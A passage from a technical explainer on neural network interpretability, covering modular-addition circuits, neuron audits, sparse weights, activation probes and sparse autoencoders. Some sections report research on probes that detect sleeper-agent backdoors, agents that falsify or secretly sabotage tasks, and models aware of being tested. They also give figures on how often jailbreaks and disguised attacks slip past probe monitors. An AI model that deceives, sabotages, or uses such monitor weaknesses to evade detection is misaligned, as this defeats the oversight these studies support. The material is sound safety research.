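which is largest, at exactly 1, when c is the right answer. The network repeats this with circles on which neighbouring numbers are two steps apart, or three, and adds up the scores. This is the result for 3 + 5 with two such frequencies:

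| Candidate c | One step apart | Two steps apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but the second widens the gap. The extra frequencies matter much more with modulus 113. On a single circle with neighbours one step apart, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

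### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues got some of their evidence from the weights alone. They applied a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each possible wave a list of numbers contains, to the embedding table. Only six of 56 frequencies were significant, and later parts of the network used five of those. They then multiplied the feed-forward block's output matrix by U to get a table linking the 512 neurons directly to the 113 answers. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall size.

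The table shows which combinations of neurons affect the answer, but the researchers had to look at activations to find out what values those combinations take when the network runs. Each of the ten combinations closely matched cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) for its frequency, which explained between 93% and 98% of its variation. Most individual neurons also fitted the account. A simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons.

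The researchers also deleted parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten combinations from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing. I find the 70% improvement the most persuasive result, because an approximation to a network usually performs worse than the network itself, and here the part that the explanation left out was making the predictions worse.

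Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track how it developed during training. The circular solution began to form after about 1,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs was still poor. Performance improved suddenly later, as the training procedure's penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Somebody watching only the test score would have thought the network learned to add all at once.

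### What later work corrected

The claim in the paper's abstract to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" is too strong. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the earlier paper never explained how the feed-forward block computes the terms the algorithm needs. The formulas multiply cosines and sines, but a ReLU neuron can only add up its inputs and set negative totals to zero. According to the later paper, the neurons jointly carry out numerical integration, approximating an integral by adding up many small terms.

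*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes other networks trained on the same task that instead add the two points on the circle. For 3 and 5 modulo 7 this gives (−1.12, −0.54), a point at 205.7°. That is half of 411.4°, so it still identifies the answer. But the point's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and shrinks almost to zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. The strength of the right answer at a given frequency therefore varies with a − b in a "pizza" network but not in a "clock" network, and researchers can use this difference to tell the two apart.

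Nearly all these networks arrange numbers in circles, as *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes in a list of seven such studies. They differ in how many circles they use and how they combine them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers use only a few frequencies, but that one-layer networks without attention use every available one, which would be 56 for modulus 113. That paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind all the variants, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reopens the question of whether clocks and pizzas are different. An explanation that fits one network very well may not fit another trained on the same task.

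### Neurons in large models

No such formula exists for most of what a language model does, so researchers reading large models tend to work neuron by neuron. Many current models use a neuron with two sets of incoming weights, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so it works as a gate. If g · h is 4, the gate is open, and the activation is about 7.9 when u · h is 2 and about −7.9 when u · h is −2. A neuron like this can add or subtract its output vector, and the two signs may have quite different effects. Cammarata therefore counts the positive and negative "poles" of each neuron separately.

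In his October 2026 essay, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By contrast, in 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

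Some of the difference comes from better tools. One neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Many of these turned out to be places where "boat" was about to come next, which the tool had missed because it analysed only the preceding text. Cammarata also thinks that neurons acquire odd-looking meanings by extending an original one. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

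Cammarata also reinterprets the classic evidence for superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 that spreads a car feature over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. He and Olah found it in 2019 and took it to be a way of storing the car feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He has never seen another published circuit of the same shape. This removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network, though others could exist.

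The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are better evidence against the hypothesis, at least for that kind of network. Cammarata trained them across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks share neurons among unrelated features when they have too few neurons, the small versions should have done this the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

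Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron, the researchers took the situations in which it affects the output and grouped them by which other neurons were involved. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A second model that saw only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison was with random text, which made the test easier. It is much easier to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage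 that could be repaired.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist. In both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output, though an automatic description based on its inputs doesn't mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By moving neurons' outputs to other layers, they also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning through most of the network. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but generally over neurons for related concepts.

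The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons selected using their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How much the neuron results prove

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is weak. It comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on what the auditor counts as one job and whether the auditor includes weaker activations. A neuron's strongest activations may all concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones include voyages in general and steam engines. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and they concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

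The choice of texts matters too, because a description that works on ordinary web text could easily fail on unusual text. testingthewaters asks which documents Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and prompts containing a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

The most informative objection so far comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep active on a token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining one token in the largest model could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

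The same post revises Goodfire's figure for a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. Goodfire kept 7.8% of the neurons in those blocks but left untouched another block that processes every token. Counting that block, Goodfire kept about 18% of the neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% was enough.

This is all consistent with the finding that most neurons have a describable function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. I think there is already good evidence that neurons are far easier to describe than researchers believed in 2023. This fits the earlier result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. The evidence that a whole behaviour has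 a short explanation in terms of neurons is much weaker.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that interference everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, each neuron could be clear on its own while the connections between neurons remained hard to read.

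### Making the weights easier to read

One response is to train networks with fewer connections, because a neuron with three incoming weights is easier to explain than one with thousands. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao's group at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

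In some of these models, even single weights can have an explanation. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds this for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in an ordinary model used for comparison. (The zeros need no explanation, so they make the overall percentage look better than it is.)

Gao's group tried to connect these sparse models to existing dense ones with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between an existing dense model and a sparse model trained alongside it. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights of the existing network itself.

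A small matrix is enough to show the idea. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two simpler ones:

- S, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
- D, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

S and D both have rank 1, so each reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. S reads the sum of the input's two components and D reads their difference. For the input (1, 1), the output is (4, 4), all of it from S, so deleting D doesn't change it. For (1, −1), the output is (2, −2), all of it from D.

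If the network only receives inputs like these, S and D are a good explanation, because each input uses only one of them. But if it only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), S and D are both active every time, and it would be better to split the matrix into its two columns. Both splits add up to the same weights, so a researcher can't choose between them without knowing what inputs the network receives.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) turned this into a training problem. Its method looks for the simplest parts that add up to the original weights, while using as few of them as possible for each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that a later version uses rank-1 parts like S and D and trains a function to predict which of them matter for each input. Deleting any combination of the inactive parts must also leave the output unchanged. *Interpreting Language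 Model Parameters* (2026) argues that this requirement stops the method from splitting one mechanism into several near-duplicates, a common problem for methods that split activations.

So far the method has worked only on small models. According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), researchers had scaled it to a transformer with 28 million weights outside its embeddings, less than a thousandth the size of Qwen3-32B. That paper reduces the computation needed by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs.

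### How a wrong reading shows itself

A researcher can miss structure by using the wrong coordinates. Networks learn to multiply modulo a prime as well as to add, but when researchers applied the usual Fourier transform to multiplication, they found every frequency present and concluded that the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used a transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 3 × 5 can be written as 3¹ × 3⁵. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, as is 15. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network is again doing addition on a circle. The network had also got unseen products right, a hint that the first reading was wrong, because this is hard to explain if the network has no regular method.

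The opposite mistake is to treat a connection that does nothing as meaningful. In the example with three arrows in two dimensions, storing A produced a read-out of −0.5 for B only because the arrows had to overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the same effect between features in a transformer. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, and a person reading the weights would mistake it for part of a circuit. Earlier work at Anthropic found that many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues score each connection by how much it changes the model's outputs and whether the change helps. If deleting a connection makes no difference or improves the predictions, the circuit was a misreading. The result depends on the texts used for the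 test, because a connection that is idle in ordinary writing might matter in a jailbreak.

Editing the weights is a more demanding check, because the researcher has to predict an improvement and then produce it. Language models have now made some impressive edits. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, and it correctly identified the game as Breakout without using any tools. They also asked it to make the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without further training. Astra traced the model's habit of getting stuck in reasoning loops to a problem in its weights, and changed 0.016% of them. The model's score on a standard maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on a test of following instructions tripled. An edit that just happened to suit the maths problems would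 probably not have helped with instructions. But different explanations of the fault could have led to the same edit, so the result is better evidence that Astra found the right weights than that its explanation is correct.

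## Training probes on activations

Information about what a model represents on a particular prompt is in its activations, not its weights. The usual way to look for it is to train a probe to predict a labelled property from the activations. Probing is closer to ordinary statistics than the field's other methods are.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents Texas. They write a few hundred sentences that involve Texas without naming it and label them 1, then write similar sentences about other states and label them 0. They run each sentence through the model and save the residual stream at one layer and one token, often the last. This gives them a labeled list of several thousand numbers for each sentence. They set some sentences aside for testing and fit a classifier to the rest, without changing the model.

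The most common classifier is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the vector of activations, w is a direction that the probe learns, b is an offset, and p is the probability that the sentence involves Texas. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is the label. This penalty is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct label.

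The other common method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations for each label and subtracts:

w = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

The score of a sentence is w · h, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means. For example, in a model with only two activations, suppose the two Texas sentences give (2, 3) and (4, 1), and the other two give (0, 1) and (2, −1). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 0), so their difference, w, is (2, 2). The halfway point (2, 1) scores 6, so the threshold is 6. Both Texas sentences score 10 and both of the others score 2, so the probe classifies all four correctly. A new sentence with activations (3, 1) scores 8, so the probe labels it as Texas.

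Difference of means works with few examples, but it can go wrong when something irrelevant varies a lot. Suppose the Texas sentences give (1, 0) and (1, 10) and the others give (−1, −2) and (−1, 8), where the second number mostly reflects sentence length. The first number separates the groups perfectly, but w is again (2, 2), the threshold is 8, and the probe gets two of the four wrong. Logistic regression would learn to rely on the first number. However, with thousands of activations and a few hundred sentences, it can separate the training examples by luck. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe only on the sentences they set aside.

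Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A simple difference of means can work surprisingly well as a probe. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* tested the method in 2024 on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers took their direction from generic pairs of texts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained nothing about the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the probe's AUROC was above 0.99. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers attributed this to a difference between the models' normal and misbehaving internal states so large that many directions would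 have separated them. Deception that nobody trained into a model on purpose may be much harder to find.

### Layers, tokens and labels

Early layers mostly represent the words themselves and the last layers mostly represent the coming output, so many researchers train probes on layers near the middle. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used a middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe can also use every layer at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations from all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers into one long vector and trained a probe on it to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. About 1.4% of attacks got past this probe, and more got past probes that used fewer layers.

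The choice of tokens matters at least as much. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful request ten tokens long, and a probe scores 8 on each of those ten and −1 on every other token. The average is −0.91, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt will miss the request. Taking the highest single score catches it, but also flags a harmless prompt in which one token scores 8 and the rest score −1. A compromise is to average over every run of ten tokens and take the highest average, which is 8 for the harmful prompt and −0.1 for the harmless one. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token.

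The labels can come from people or from another model. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled many of the prompts for the Gemini probes. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on synthetic conversations and used GPT-4o to label the real conversations in the test set. Human checkers agreed with those labels 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% agreement among the human annotators. A probe will also learn anything else that correlates with the label. If every Texas sentence mentions cattle and none of the others do, the probe may detect cattle instead of Texas, and testing it on held-out sentences written in the same way won't reveal the mistake.

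Another difficulty is that a label often covers a whole conversation, while a monitor has to score each token as the model produces it. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless question before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting the penalty at each token by the exponential of the probe's own score there. The low-scoring early tokens in a harmful conversation then add almost nothing to the total penalty, so the probe can score them as harmless. A single high score in a harmless conversation still adds a large penalty.

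### Did the probe find the information or learn the task?

A probe can also be non-linear. Adding a hidden layer lets it detect properties that don't correspond to one direction, but it also makes the probe better at working out the answer for itself. (Some researchers give a linear probe the features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations.)

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this problem. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can recognise each word could memorise its tag. To test how easily a probe could do this, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. These labels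 contain no grammar, so a probe can only predict them well by memorising words. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

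The large hidden layer improved accuracy by only 0.1 points, but made the probe so good at memorising that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to keep probes simple, randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, but it didn't reliably reduce memorising. Selectivity also complicated a standard comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because it makes individual words easier to identify.

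*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model is a pure memoriser. The objection is reasonable, and it means that selectivity captures only one way a probe can get a misleadingly high score, which is by memorising. Voita and Titov proposed an alternative in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They count the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The total covers both the probe and its mistakes, so a property counts as easy to extract only if a simple probe can predict it well.

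A control task is most useful when it matches the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they must have detected something besides position. The average gap in AUROC was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

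### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Even a highly selective probe only shows that the information is present. It might be left over from an earlier step, and the later layers might never read it. A probe for sentence length could be very accurate in a model whose answers have nothing to do with sentence length. (The reverse mistake is also possible, since a probe may fail because it is too simple for the way the network stores the property.)

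Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses a property by deleting it. If a probe has direction w, the deletion is

h′ = h − ((h · w) / |w|²) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w. In the first example above, w is (2, 2). The Texas sentence (2, 3) becomes (−0.5, 0.5), and so does the sentence (0, 1), which wasn't about Texas. The other Texas sentence and the other non-Texas sentence both become (1.5, −1.5). No probe of any kind could now tell the two groups apart.

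In a real network, deleting one direction is rarely enough because other directions carry some of the same information. The researchers fitted a new probe after each deletion, deleted the directions it used, and continued until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. They did this to the final activations of the language model BERT and measured how often the model could still predict the right word. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, the model predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

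| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions removed | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

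The 12-tag result is the clearest evidence that BERT uses a property. Deleting the 264 directions related to part of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by less than five. The grammatical-relation result is much weaker evidence, because BERT's activation vectors have only 768 entries and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them.

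A probe can accurately detect information that the model doesn't need. In one study, a probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but deleting that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the deletion mattered.

In this test, the input included the word that BERT had to predict. Elazar and colleagues also ran the test with the word hidden, as in BERT's original training. Deleting phrase starts then lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random deletion did. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the end. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance can't prove that a network doesn't use a property, because it may contain a second copy that the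 probes missed. Deleting a property can also remove related information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the deleted labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for the 45 tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case they had removed more than they intended.

Researchers can also add a probe's direction to the activations, which tests whether it changes behaviour.

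### Probes as cheap monitors

A monitor only has to recognise harmful requests, so a probe can serve as one even if the model never uses the information the probe detects.

Probes need little extra computation because they read activations that the model has already computed. Running a second language model over every conversation, by contrast, can double a company's costs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while using the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a monitor would need about 8 billion. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they were monitoring.

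Google now uses probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. According to Kramár and colleagues, the main obstacle was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. They tested this by placing harmful requests inside huge collections of computer code. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
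|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe did reasonably well on short prompts, but on long ones it missed almost every attack because averaging diluted the scores of the few harmful tokens. Relying on the highest scores instead caught every attack but flagged nearly half the harmless prompts. Training on long prompts solved both problems but made training 22 times more expensive. The researchers therefore chose the ten-token window, which did nearly as well after training on short prompts alone.

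Real inputs can differ from the training data in ways other than length. The averaging probe also missed 70% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while the chosen probe missed 2%. But the chosen probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. More varied training data should help with differences that developers can anticipate, but attackers can look for others.

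### When harmful requests are rare

When harmful requests are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 90% of harmful requests and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the probe detects 90 of them. It also raises an alarm on 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are correct, or about 8%. A company that blocked every request that set off the probe would block about 11 harmless requests for each harmful one.

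Kramár and colleagues accounted for this by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set the alarm threshold. In the example, cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are correct to about 47%, if the probe still detected 90% of harmful requests.

The other solution is to send the alarms to a second classifier that uses more compute. It would have to read only about 1% of the traffic. If it had the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real attacks and only about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 89% of the final alarms would be correct. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. However, when Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on jailbreak attempts, the probe's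 scores agreed less closely with those of a separate language model than the scores of two language models did with each other. Combining the probe with a language model also worked better than combining the two language models.

Anthropic built its newer jailbreak defence on this finding. A linear probe reads every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on a smaller Claude model, and the final score combines the scores from both. In a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. The system cost about a fortieth as much as running one language-model classifier on all traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking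 it and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight forbidden questions they were given.

Gemini's designers use two thresholds, so that the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest. Their best combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but both error estimates were uncertain enough that the ranking could change.

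A probe for deception can have a high AUROC and still miss many deceptive agents when false alarms are kept rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed AI agents' work through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the agents that had falsified something, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. The false-alarm rates are per turn, so even at 1%, an honest agent that took 20 turns would have about an 18% chance of setting off at least one alarm if the turns were independent.

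*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results in new situations. The researchers trained probes on written examples of false statements, then tested them on agents that were secretly sabotaging their tasks. Larger probes with more training data generalized well to these agents and beat every text monitor that saw only the agents' actions. False alarms may still be a problem in real use. The researchers also note that the probes can be only as accurate as the model's beliefs, so they wouldn't flag a false statement that the model believes.

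### Probing for something nobody can label

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to probe for than harmful requests. An expert can label a request as harmful or harmless by reading it, but nobody has a reliable set of examples in which a model recognised a test without saying so.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and abilities, Anthropic describes using a difference of means to get round this. It generated prompts that openly described a situation as a test and prompts that described the same situation without saying so, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The resulting direction might represent a model's suspicion that it is being tested, or only that it has just read the word "test". Anthropic found the probe "somewhat noisy", and its scores agreed only weakly with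 those from an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in words.

The researchers therefore used the probe mainly as supporting evidence. They selected examples where the verbaliser described a test and the probe's score was in the top 5%. In one, Claude was playing a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test.

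Anthropic graded Mythos's responses and the verbaliser's descriptions, and found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports these results as a range of 8% to 17% and wrongly attributes them to a linear probe.

The same system card describes emotion probes, which the researchers built from synthetic stories about characters feeling emotions such as sadness, calm and anger. When Claude answered questions about its own circumstances, the probes' readings had correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 with another model's ratings of the emotion in the answers. But the probes respond to emotion in any character in the text, including the user and people in a story, so a high reading for sadness doesn't show whose sadness the model is representing.

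## Splitting activations into features

Anthropic's researchers could build a probe for sadness because they had already decided to look for sadness. To look for features without labels, a researcher collects activations from many tokens, finds a set of directions that could account for them, and then tries to work out what each direction means.

### Principal components and sparse coding

Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1901, is the standard statistical method for splitting data into directions. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. No other set with the same number of directions rebuilds the data more accurately. Elman used PCA to plot the activations of a language network.

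But PCA can't return more directions than an activation vector has entries, and those directions must be at right angles to each other, so it can't recover features in superposition. If only one of the three features from the earlier example, with arrows at 3, 11 and 7 o'clock, is present at a time, and each is present equally often, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction. PCA's choice of axes is then arbitrary, and at least two of the arrows won't line up with either axis.

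Sparse coding allows more directions than dimensions, on condition that each activation uses only a few of them. In 1996 Olshausen and Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes. As Barez and colleagues recount, the results matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well. The list of directions is called a dictionary, and the task is to find a dictionary D and a list of strengths z such that

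h ≈ Dz, with few entries of z different from zero.

Without the second condition, infinitely many combinations of strengths would give the same h. Older algorithms such as K-SVD search for the best z separately for every activation, which is too slow for billions of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also worried that a strong search method might recover information that is present in the activations but that the network itself cannot access.

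### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that estimates z in one step. An encoder turns the activation h into feature strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

This is the same form as a transformer's feed-forward block, which is why Bricken and colleagues thought an SAE would be about as good as the network at reading its own features. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many times more features than entries in h. Training minimises the average of

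|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. Penalizing the number of active features would be more natural, but that number usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so its gradient would be no use for training. The columns of W₂ normally have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to match.

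The three arrows make an SAE small enough to work through by hand. Let the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ be the arrows A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), with no added constants, and let h be (1.8, 0.4).

1. The dot products of h with A, B and C are 1.8, −0.55 and −1.25.
2. The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, so z = (1.8, 0, 0).
3. The decoder adds up the arrows at these strengths, giving ĥ = 1.8 × A = (1.8, 0).

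The SAE represents this activation as 1.8 units of feature A and leaves out the 0.4 in the second position, so the squared error is 0.16. With λ at 0.4, the sparsity penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, and the total loss is 0.88.

An encoder that output a strength of only 1.6 would score better. The error would rise to 0.20, but the penalty would fall to 0.64, for a total of 0.84. So the penalty trains the SAE to underestimate the strength of features even when they are clearly present, a problem known as shrinkage.

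Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the function that decides which features are active. Suppose the encoder produces 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 for five features:

| Function | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Everything above zero | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | The two largest | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |
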